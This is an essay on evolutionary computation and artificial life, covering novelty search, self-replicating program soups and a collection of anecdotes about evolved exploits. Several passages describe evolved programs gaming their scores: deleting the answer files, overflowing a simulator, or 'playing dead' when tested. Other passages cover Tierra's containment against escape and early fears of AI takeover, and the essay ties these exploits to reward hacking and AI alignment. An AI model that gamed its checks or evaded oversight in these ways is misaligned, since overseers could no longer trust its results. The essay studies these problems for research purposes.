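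Some researchers have used surprise itself as the score. Surprise search predicts what the population will do next from its recent behaviour and rewards individuals that depart from the prediction. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it performed about as well as novelty search in the hard maze. In the most deceptive maze, objective-based search failed in all 100 runs.

### Are unplanned results good results?

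Stanley draws large conclusions from this work in his slides on Picbreeder, where he writes that "the path to success is through not trying to succeed". Lehman and Stanley are more careful in their 2011 paper, where they say it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search. They claim that an objective is only one kind of information that can guide a search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score indicates how to reach it.

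The mazes support this narrower claim well, but they don't show that unplanned results are good, because Lehman and Stanley judged success by whether a robot reached the exit. They didn't use that objective to select parents, but they still used it to decide when to stop a run. A run of novelty search in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials, and nearly all of them ended away from the exit.

They also chose what would count as different, and wrote that this measure "must be fitted to the domain". Comparing robots by their final positions works well in a maze because the exit is a position. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in quite different places looked the same, and novelty search succeeded in just 11 runs out of 40. Recording a robot's position 200 times during a trial did not slow the search significantly. But when they removed two outer walls,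 robots could count as novel by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, compared with 2 for objective-based search.

Novelty search does not protect against evolved exploits either. A creature that Sims' collision bug threw into the air would have landed where no other creature had been, so novelty search would have bred from it and perhaps put it in the archive. A falling tower would have been selected too, although identical towers would not have taken over the population. Novelty search can keep a population from getting stuck on an exploit, but it does not distinguish the exploit from the behaviour the researcher hoped for.

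People still have to choose among the results of a search without objectives. Lehman and Stanley note that their maze robots could keep evolving complex ways to stop at slightly different points forever, and that a human observer would find this underwhelming. Stanley's Picbreeder car came from images that people had chosen because they liked them, and the site's best-known pictures are a small selection from almost 10,000.

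Ray later did this kind of selection himself. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* describes how he bred block creatures like Sims' for their beauty and strangeness. He wanted a striking but almost motionless creature to move more, and one of its offspring exploded because the forces on it were too great for the physics software. Tim Taylor and Colm Massey had stopped trials in which creatures broke the physics like this. Ray instead reasoned that an explosion is a kind of motion, bred from the creature, and then selected offspring that took longer and longer to explode. The final one scatters into spinning parts and pulls itself together again. He also let creatures pick up unnatural amounts of momentum, since he wanted an emotional response from viewers and not accurate physics.

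From Ray's point of view, novelty search is also limited by a maze that never changes. In 2019 Stanley, Lehman and two colleagues released POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the two-legged robots that cross them. Quanta Magazine describes one robot that crossed flat ground by dragging its knee. The program then moved it to a course with tree stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. When it returned to the flat course, it finished much faster. POET's tasks evolved along with its robots, but the researchers had still decided that the robots should cross courses.

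### Choosing an observer

More recent work explicitly defines open-endedness relative to an observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* gives two mathematical conditions, both based on how well a learning observer can predict a system's output. The output is novel if, for an observer who stopped learning today, later output would always include something harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the past output always makes future output easier to predict.

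Under this definition, an open-ended system's output must be both novel and learnable. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. AdA, a program that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, met both conditions for about a month of training before its novelty levelled off. What counts as interesting depends on which prediction errors the observer chooses to care about, and for AI research the definition treats humans as the pre-eminent observers. The same series of aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a more advanced alien.

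In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), Kumar, Lu and colleagues, including Stanley, used a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, as the observer. They mainly used CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the internet to convert both into lists of numbers, so that a picture's list is close to the list for a fitting description.

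Kumar and colleagues searched for a simulation whose pictures matched a written prompt, for a set of simulations that looked as different as possible from each other, and for a single simulation that kept producing new pictures. In the last search, the program compared each picture with the most similar earlier one from the same simulation, and gave higher scores to simulations in which these similarities were lower. This amounts to novelty search with one neighbour, using CLIP's representation of the pictures as the space of behaviours.

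The searches found unfamiliar flocking patterns in a version of Craig Reynolds' boids, and new cell-like forms in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life whose cells take continuous values instead of being either live or dead. They also found grid rules that kept producing novelty, as the Game of Life does. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) continues this work in Lenia, using foundation models to drive the search towards new developments.

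Kumar and colleagues write that their approach "outsources the subjectivity" of measuring open-endedness to the model's way of representing pictures. They chose CLIP because such models' similarity ratings often match people's, so the measure still depends indirectly on human taste. The method also compares only pictures, so two colonies of programs that behaved quite differently would count as the same if they looked alike on the screen. And optimising a model's ratings brings back an explicit score, which a search could in principle raise by producing pictures that CLIP rates as new but people find dull.

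### Replicators from random bytes

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, rather than a hand-written ancestor like the one in Tierra. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The system does not score programs. At each step, it joins two of them end to end, runs the result as a single program, and splits it again. Because instructions can overwrite other instructions, either half may come out changed.

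Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got similar results in several other languages, but not in SUBLEQ, a very sparse language whose shortest known replicators are much longer. They concluded that self-replicators in most of their set-ups arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other, and less from random starting bytes or mutation.

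Some of the same researchers revised this conclusion two years later. The 2024 work had recognised replicators by their takeover, when the soup suddenly became easy to compress. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs, so they could record when the first replicator appeared even if it soon died out. They then compared the soup with programs made by drawing bytes at random:

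| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs running each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup had come to write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

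The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program that starts with 64 can more easily copy itself to the matching position in its neighbour. Drawing a whole new program each time changes many more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried replacing only about one byte in 200 at a time. With the best mixture of bytes, this method took 1.9 million programs, which was still fewer than the soup took.

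The interactions did about six times better than unguided chance, and the best mixtures came from people who knew what a replicator needs. But Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way of finding replicators. Interaction matters once a replicator exists, because a replicator can spread only by copying itself over other programs. When the researchers blocked the copying of longer combinations of code, replicators still appeared but did not take over. The striking takeover had made the interactions look more inventive than they were.

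The researchers don't use scores to select programs in these soups, but they do decide which event to look for. Their detector gives each program up to 64 points for how reliably it copies itself, and they call it a replicator if it reaches 48, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) reintroduced tasks in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided about half a million random programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated its polynomial correctly was certain to be selected for an interaction, before any deduction for slowness, while other programs had a 30 per cent chance. Even a correct program still had to copy itself, because the system never copied programs.

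Programs evolved that could do both. Populations that worked on a single hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded partial progress. Programs succeeded on the hard tasks when one pairing in twenty could bring together programs from anywhere in the soup, so code for an easy polynomial could spread and become the starting point for a harder one. Cicala and colleagues cite Lehman and Stanley's work to explain why the isolated populations failed, but their own remedy was to set many objectives instead of none.

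The earliest successful replicators in these runs used all 32 bytes of a program for copying and had no room for arithmetic. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, and the number of solved polynomials fell, recovering only after a more compact replicator took over. The first takeover was a success by the standard of Ray's essay, in which people only watch, but Cicala and colleagues also wanted the programs to solve polynomials.

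## When was an evolved exploit called a discovery, and when a bug?

Most evolved exploits were never published. A researcher who noticed one usually fixed the experiment and published the run that worked, and the exploit became a story to tell colleagues. Lehman and colleagues wanted to record these stories before people forgot them. They sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The collection went online in March 2018 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

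Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four groups:

- Misspecified fitness functions: the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted, as with Karl Sims' falling towers.
- Unintended debugging: the evolved result took advantage of a fault in software or hardware.
- Exceeded expectations: the result was legitimate, but better or stranger than the researcher had thought possible. Kenneth Stanley's car is in this group.
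- Convergence with biology: something evolved that also occurs in nature, such as the parasites in Tierra.

Nearly all the results that annoyed someone are in the collection's first two groups, so assigning a story to a group also meant judging it.

The collection is good evidence that exploits turned up in many laboratories, but poor evidence of how often. The organisers picked the best stories, and nobody knows how many researchers saw the call and had nothing to send, or had given up on digital evolution after a bad experience. Contributors reported their own surprise, sometimes about twenty years later. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers tell such stories to people who dismiss digital evolution as "only a simulation", which gave contributors a reason to write about creativity rather than careless code. Lehman and colleagues suggest that somebody could survey the field, or even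 record experimenters' physiological signals while they work.

In three well-known cases, the researchers' own papers give an independent check on how people told the story later.

### The circuit that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

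Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each generation had 50 circuits. Thompson's equipment fed each of them five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during every burst. The score was

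| *k*₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) | / 10

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than one per cent. When Thompson set them equal, a circuit that passed its input straight through to its output earned a small score, because the equipment measured the two tones slightly differently. Populations got stuck on such circuits. Thompson called them "useless" and adjusted the constants until these circuits scored zero.

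At generation 220, the best circuit still mostly copied its input. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed a randomly chosen cell at a constant value, kept it fixed if the circuit worked as well as before, and then tried another. This left only 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit work less well. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson thought they probably affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

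Later retellings describe the circuit as more fragile than Thompson's paper does. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it evolved. When he heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening, the output was wrong a small fraction of the time. When he moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected trouble on a second chip but did not test one in this paper.

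Thompson called the circuit's performance "a surprising feat". He had set no rules about its structure because he wanted evolution to use physical effects that engineers normally exclude to keep their designs understandable. The circuit went against the intentions of the chip's designers, but not his own. The circuits that copied their input also exploited a physical quirk, but one in his measuring equipment, and he got rid of them.

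He did treat the circuit's dependence on its surroundings as the problem still to be solved. He planned to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a circuit that worked on all of them would score well. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, evolvable hardware had still not found a mainstream application about 25 years later, though engineers now use the small differences between nominally identical chips to give each chip a unique identity.

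### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, in this case 25 kHz. Oscillators usually rely on capacitors for their timing, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip, so he tried to do without them. He built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways through a grid of electronic switches.

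Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In Layzell's first attempts, which rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to start from. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was just noise. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score for any frequency *f* above 60 Hz as

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

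Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. A steady 20 kHz signal gets 20,000*k* for its frequency. A signal that varies between 10 and 20 kHz and averages 15 kHz gets half of 15,000*k*. A circuit with a signal below 60 Hz gets only *a*, because Layzell did not want to reward it for picking up 50 Hz mains hum.

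Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some circuits from other runs also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The equipment sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals seem to have been steady enough for that long to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. The output voltage of one of the non-oscillating circuits rose when somebody held a hand near it.

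These circuits failed as oscillators, and Bird and Layzell say plainly that the circuits had exploited a score that rewarded amplifiers. But the paper is about how new senses evolve, and for that subject the failures were more interesting than the successes. Bird and Layzell mainly compare them to the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which were once part of the jaw and before that supported gills. Nobody had given the circuits a sensor for radio waves. In a simulation, the researcher has to decide beforehand which signals can affect an organism, so Bird and Layzell argue that a truly new sensor can evolve only in a physical device.

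They knew of one earlier example. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed current between electrodes in a solution of iron salts and rewarded the system with more current when it responded as he wanted. In about half a day, the iron threads that grew in the dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while he had an oscilloscope connected to them, because current flowed through it to ground. Bird and Layzell describe these cases under "other environmental effects" and do not call the soldering iron case a discovery. They admit that such circuits do not always generalise well, and compare them to organisms that specialise in very stable habitats.

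The press was more generous. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" behind the result. Bird and Layzell had themselves chosen the flattering name "radio" for the circuit, which amplified interference from office computers.

### The brake that felt no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a computer engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, began evolving programs to stop aircraft as they land. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the braking pressure on the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt 1998) takes its requirements from a US Air Force specification. The program had to stop planes weighing 4 to 25 tonnes within 335 metres, without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable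 or slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g.

These limits leave a braking program little margin. The most energetic planes in the specification carry 88.1 million joules, so stopping one with a constant force over the full 335 metres takes 263 kilonewtons. A program that brakes too gently at first must pull much harder later.

Feldt therefore expected evolution to take many generations. Instead, Lehman and colleagues report, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious, found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, and then checked the simulator. The evolved programs were braking with such enormous force that the simulator sometimes calculated a number too large to store, which rolled over to zero.

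Sixteen bits, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Adding 1 to 65,535 resets the bits to 0, so a simulator that stores forces this way would record 65,536 newtons as zero. Feldt's score penalised strain on the plane, the cable and the pilot. An evolved program that pulled hard enough to overflow the calculation was therefore scored as very gentle, though it would have torn a real plane apart.

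Feldt doesn't mention the overflow in his 1998 paper. He does insist that the environment used to evaluate programs must be free from errors, because it is "a single point of failure", and he may well have been thinking of his own simulator. None of the 80 evolved programs he published was perfect. When each was tested on 10,000 simulated landings, the best failed 392 and the average was about 1,300 failures.

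In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) then mapped the landings on which most of 400 evolved programs failed, and used the map to draw up questions for the client. None of the programs had overloaded the cable, so perhaps a cheaper cable would do. The specification gave the maximum force on the hook only for certain masses and speeds, and programs tended to fail just below them, so perhaps the client should state a continuous rule.

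By 2002 Feldt had built a system that used an evolution-like search to look for revealing tests of software written by people, and it found faults in both the software and its specification. In the abstract of his thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), he compares the search to organisms exploiting a niche, with the software under test as the niche. He had meanwhile become doubtful about using evolved programs directly in systems that people depend on, because the programs were so hard to understand.

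Lehman and colleagues write that insights from the braking experiment led to theories about using evolution in software testing, and that Feldt's papers were later considered important early works in what is now called search-based software engineering. The connection is plausible, since a search that finds a simulator's faults by accident might also find them when designed to. However, the evidence for it is mainly an account published two decades later with Feldt as a co-author. Others had also had the idea before him, as his thesis cites a 1996 paper by Jones, Sthamer and Eyres on testing software with genetic algorithms, published the year before the overflow.

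### Nine cases compared

In the table's fourth column, the descriptions of Thompson's circuit and the radio come from the original papers. The others come from Lehman and colleagues, who wrote with the researchers involved.

| What the researchers asked for | What evolved | Did it work in reality? | What they called it | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit that tells two tones apart | 32 cells, some not wired to the output | Yes, on that chip and near that temperature | "a surprising feat" | Planned to evolve on many chips at once |
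| A 25 kHz oscillator | An amplifier of radio signals from computers | Yes as a receiver, no as an oscillator | A novel sensor | Wrote a paper on how sensors evolve |
| Fast gaits for a six-legged robot, including one with no feet on the ground | Walking upside down on its elbows | Shown in simulation | Unexpected but valid | Filled a gap in their set of gaits |
| Ways to move a box with a gripper that cannot open | Hitting the box so that it forced the gripper open | Not reported | A way round their intent | Not reported |
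| A better lens system | A design with one lens over 20 metres thick | No | "not realistic" | Not reported |
| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at one point | No | A violation of physics | Repaired the model, then ended the collaboration |
| A smooth aircraft brake | Forces so large that the simulator recorded zero | No | "an exceedingly poor solution" | Worked on evolution as a testing tool |
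| A repaired sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list | It ran, but sorted nothing | A loophole in the tests | Changed the score or banned the behaviour |
| Organisms that do not evolve to replicate faster | Organisms that stopped replicating under test | They lived only in software | "playing dead" | Changed the test twice |

The elbow-walker and the gripper have the most in common, since both got around a restriction that the researchers expected to hold. Antoine Cully and his team were evolving many gaits so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. Their algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and they assumed that it would find none for the combination in which no foot did. The other group had disabled a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a box clumsily.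 Instead, the arm evolved to sweep across the table, force its fingers open against the box and carry it off.

Lehman and colleagues put the elbow-walker under exceeded expectations and the gripper under unintended debugging. They report no simulator fault in either case, so the purpose of each restriction explains the difference better than physics does. Cully's team wanted as many different gaits as possible, and a robot with broken feet might need to walk on its elbows. The other group had disabled the gripper to see what the arm would do without it, and they couldn't learn that from an arm that regained the use of its gripper.

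The elbow-walker benefited from a lenient rule. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so it did not matter what the robot's feet did before it flipped onto its back. Thomas Miconi and Alastair Channon had ignored the start of each trial to stop creatures from scoring by falling. Cully's team ignored it to judge the gait once it was regular, and none of them seems to have objected when the robot flipped over during that time.

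Physical validity mattered most when somebody meant to build the result. One lens design beat earlier solutions by a factor of two, but it contained a lens 20 metres thick, which no telescope maker can use. An exploit in a video game only has to work inside the game. An evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves in the Atari game *Q\*bert* that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. Lehman and colleagues call this a bug, but in the same passage they say it raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

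Researchers sometimes settled the question with a test. Babak Hodjat was trying out a computing platform on a standard problem in which a program must forward the right one of several signals. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this, so his team assumed they had found an exploit. Expecting to expose an error in the scoring, the team checked one solution on every possible input, and the solution was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the platform evaluated them. Like Thompson's circuit, it would presumably have failed on a platform that worked differently, but it did the task the team had set, and they stopped calling it an exploit.

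Researchers could also count an exploit as a discovery if it resembled something in living things. In the digital evolution system Avida, some genomes suddenly doubled in length. An organism copied its instructions in a loop and checked after each one whether it had reached the end. A mutation added a second copying step to the loop, so the check came only after every two instructions. If the genome had 51 instructions, the organism checked after 50 and again after 52, missed the end, and copied the whole genome a second time before stopping at 102. A programmer would call this an error in the loop, but Lehman and colleagues classed it as convergence with biology because whole genomes sometimes duplicate in nature too.

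Antoine Frénoy nearly discarded a result because he lacked such a comparison. As a master's student he used a program called Aevol, in which organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. After the researchers increased the fitness penalty for secretion, most populations soon lost the genes for it, but each time he repeated the experiment, some populations kept them. He found that these genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so mutations could rarely remove one without damaging the other. He thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software. At a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that genes overlap in nature too, and that biologists did not yet fully understand how selection acts on overlapping genes.

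The label also depended on the kind of publication, since researchers write journal articles on optimisation to report results that beat earlier ones, and collections of anecdotes to tell good stories. Christian Gagné and his co-authors published their lens work in 2008 under a title that called it "human-competitive". Ten years later the collection, to which Gagné contributed, told the story under a heading about "absurdly thick lenses". Both descriptions are fair, since the design did outperform earlier ones by the formal specification.

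No single standard sorts all nine cases into discoveries and bugs, but the purpose of the person describing the exploit comes closest. Thompson, like Bird and Layzell, was studying what unconstrained evolution would do with real hardware, so almost anything it did was a finding. People who needed a lens, a molecule or a working sort program had no use for an exploit unless they took up a different question, as Feldt did.

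### How much of this was delight?

Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often viewed evolved exploits as "a frustrating distraction" rather than something worth studying. This is stronger evidence than the cheerful remarks in their paper, because they were trying to show that digital evolution is creative and had good reason to play down the frustration.

In the worst case, evolved exploits ended a collaboration. The computer scientist William Punch was working with physicists who wanted a new low-energy structure, something like a buckyball, which is a hollow cage of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the energy it calculated served as the score. Evolution found very low energies by putting all the atoms in the same place. The irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked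 in return why the physicists' model had allowed this. The physicists repaired the model, but quit when the next run broke another physical law.

Punch's side saw the exploit as information about the model, while the physicists thought it wasted their time. The story comes from Punch's side because the physicists were unlikely to be on a mailing list about digital evolution. If other partners left in the same way, their opinions are missing from the collection too.

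In a geophysics project, Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues were delighted by an evolved exploit before anyone recognised it as one. They were trying to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and evolution produced layouts with very high scores by a standard geological criterion. Then an expert looked at the chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that, to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data", they could not be a solution.

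Charles Ofria's first reaction to the organisms that stopped replicating when they were being tested was "surprise and confusion". The developers of NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots to get past obstacles, had to remove a bug that let the robots wiggle up player-built walls they were meant to walk around. Robots that could climb any wall didn't need to learn how to get around one.

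People found these stories funny. Lehman and colleagues say the stories provided "comic relief during talks", and Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* introduced the collection to fans of funny science, using the wall-climbing robots as its example. But researchers could laugh at a fault after repairing it without having welcomed it when it ruined a run. In the collection's accounts of misspecified scores and bugs, they usually treated the result as an error, repaired the set-up and carried on with the original project.

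This attitude had a drawback. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers all know about these exploits but that the academic literature hardly mentions them. They say this is because scientists consider surprise too subjective to report, the exploits often had nothing to do with the question under study, and journals expect authors to describe the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Beginners therefore read about methods that seem to work on the first attempt. Feldt did not mention the overflow in 1998, which fits this pattern.

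### Advice for the next experiment

Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to distrust their ability to write a good fitness function and to expect to revise it several times. They also recommend looking, as an adversary would, for ways to exploit design decisions that seem harmless, and regularly inspecting what evolves in a simulator as well as the fitness scores. They say anyone applying evolution in the real world, especially where safety is at stake, should supervise it carefully.

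Looking at the results takes little effort and would have exposed many of the cases. A glance at the carbon atoms or the lens is enough, and Peter Krcah found his somersaulting jumpers by watching them. Inspection works less well on programs. In one experiment on automatic program repair, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the scoring routine gave every program full marks. The researchers found this only by examining the programs by hand. In another project, they limited the processor time a program could use, and the programs that evolved slept forever.

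Ofria's experience shows why one repair may not be enough. Once he understood how his organisms were getting past his test for faster mutants, he gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates kept rising, though less than before. Organisms replicated faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed those tasks at random, only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could still benefit from the tasks afterwards. Ofria finally stopped testing mutants separately. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment, and removed any organism as soon as it would have outpaced its ancestors.

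Lehman and colleagues also connect their collection to AI safety. They write that its misspecified fitness functions illustrate a worry among researchers in that field that optimising a sensible-looking reward can have perverse results. They mention reward hacking and the wider problem of AI alignment, which is getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They offer their anecdotes as concrete examples of how hard it is to foresee what behaviour an incentive will produce, and how often researchers have to revise a score before they get what they wanted.

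They point out that biologists who breed proteins for practical uses face the same problem. These biologists have a first rule, "you get what you select for". Testing for exactly the right property is often slow, so biologists select for something easier to measure, and often get a protein that passes the easier test but doesn't do the job.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that people could use digital evolution to develop intuitions about incentives before designing rewards for AI systems. They do not test whether this practice carries over to AI systems. Their evidence is that experienced researchers get better at anticipating what will evolve, though they concede that even these researchers sometimes get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

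## Did anyone at the time read these results as warnings?

Lehman and colleagues connected evolved exploits with AI safety in 2018, when some of the experiments were more than twenty years old. People inside and outside artificial life had published warnings while the work was new, but these were rarely about badly written scoring rules. One of the earliest was that programs might escape, and it led to a change in Tierra's design.

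### Keeping the programs in

Thomas Ray first planned to let self-copying programs compete in the memory of a real computer. Levy reports that he meant to use an isolated machine labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Someone could still have moved the programs to another machine, carelessly or deliberately. From there, Levy explains, they might have reached the University of Delaware's shared computers and then the international network.

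A year earlier, in November 1988, a student at Cornell had released the Internet Worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin write in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990) that it brought computing to a standstill at many major universities and national laboratories. Unlike the worm, Ray's programs would evolve. Levy compares them to insects that become immune to DDT, since selection would favour whichever programs were hardest to eradicate.

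When Ray visited New Mexico in 1989, Christopher Langton and Farmer suggested a better way to contain his creatures. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so Ray could invent a computer with its own machine language and simulate it inside a real one. If the number 12 meant "copy" in the invented language, a real processor would treat it as some other instruction, or as none, so a creature taken away on a disk would not run.

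In his paper on the synthesis of life, Ray gave three reasons for evolving programs on a virtual computer instead of a real one. The most urgent was the threat of evolving viruses that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. He also wanted a system that would outlast any particular model of computer. Third, the machine code of real computers is brittle. He admitted that this might make the other two reasons irrelevant, because programs written in it might never evolve much.

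Farmer and Belin wrote that "all responsible researchers" in artificial life contained their programs in a similar way. They also expected somebody to eventually create a computer virus with a robust capacity to evolve.

Farmer and Belin also worried about a more distant future. They predicted that artificial organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years, with effects that could be larger than those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. They estimated, from rough figures for the number and speed of neurons, that computers would have about the raw power of a human brain by 2025. They expected economic and political pressure to push artificial organisms towards human intelligence and beyond, at which point the organisms might compete with people. They were most frightened by the prospect of self-reproducing war machines, which people might be unable to dismantle even if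 everyone agreed to try.

Even so, they did not want to stop. They thought artificial life could become either "the ugliest terrestrial disaster" or humanity's most beautiful creation, and that shunning it without deeper thought would be shallow.

An escaped Tierran creature would have copied itself and evolved, as Ray wanted, so it would not have been an evolved exploit. But it would have been running on machines whose owners had not agreed to it.

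### A reserve for wild software

By 1994 Ray wanted his creatures on the network after all, inside linked copies of Tierra. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995), he asked people to donate their computers' spare processor time. He still hoped for a digital Cambrian explosion.

He explained that on a single machine, a more complex program could not beat one of twenty to sixty bytes that quickly copied itself, because nothing else was worth doing. On a network, the available processor time would vary with the habits of thousands of users. A creature that could detect idle machines and move to them would have more time to copy itself. Some creatures might migrate around the planet every day to stay on the dark side, where people were asleep.

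Ray planned to let this evolution run without steering it towards useful software. He argued that people who knew only algae could not have imagined corn, and that even a complete description of corn would not have told them how to breed algae into it. He proposed that "digital naturalists" observe the wild programs and look for useful ones. Others would then breed these in captivity and neuter them before sale, so that they could not multiply on the customer's computer.

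Ray told people who feared an escape that his creatures would be only data on any real machine. He compared Tierra to a mail program. No one can control the people who write messages, and some are malicious, but their messages do no harm on the network because they are just data. He also promised hard limits on how much each creature could send. *Network Tierra FAQ*, a page on Ray's website, adds that if a creature asked to move to a network address, the system would substitute the closest address of a computer running Tierra. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

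At a workshop on the network version, Shimomura distinguished what people want a system to do, what they think it does, and what it really does. He worried mainly about human attackers, who might write a creature that competed well in the reserve while using the donated computers to crack codes. Ray answered that the extra work would be a handicap, so selection would eliminate either the creature or its code-cracking. Some participants thought a talented programmer could get around this, and everyone agreed that an attacker could flood the reserve with such creatures from fake machines. But nobody there thought it realistic that creatures would escape and run wild.

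Ray (1996) even wrote that the virtual system provided "absolute security". That was too strong, since it assumed that the simulator had no faults. Karl Sims had already warned that evolving creatures would find any bug that leaked energy, and Tierra's own creatures had evolved to get double processor time from a rule about memory. Escaping the simulator would have been much harder. A creature would have needed both a fault that let it write outside the simulated memory and code that did something useful there. Evolution could hardly have reached this by small steps, because a partial escape would not have helped a creature reproduce.

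### Whose story is it?

Critics in the humanities were more concerned with how researchers talked about the programs than with where the programs might go. In "Narratives of Artificial Life", Hayles asks how anyone in the late twentieth century could believe, or claim to believe, that computer code is alive. She answers that stories are a large part of the reason. Tierra displays a bar chart of how many programs there are of each length. Someone then has to read the code to find out how the programs have changed, and this reader interprets the changes as a struggle between hosts and parasites.

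A promotional video by the Santa Fe Institute shows Tierra's creatures as stylised ants, although they have no bodies apart from their code. They reproduce in a landscape that represents the inside of a computer, and a death's head stands for the reaper, the routine that removes old and faulty programs. According to Hayles, such images blur the difference between an organism's behaviour and a program's execution, and so introduce the idea of independent agents with purposes.

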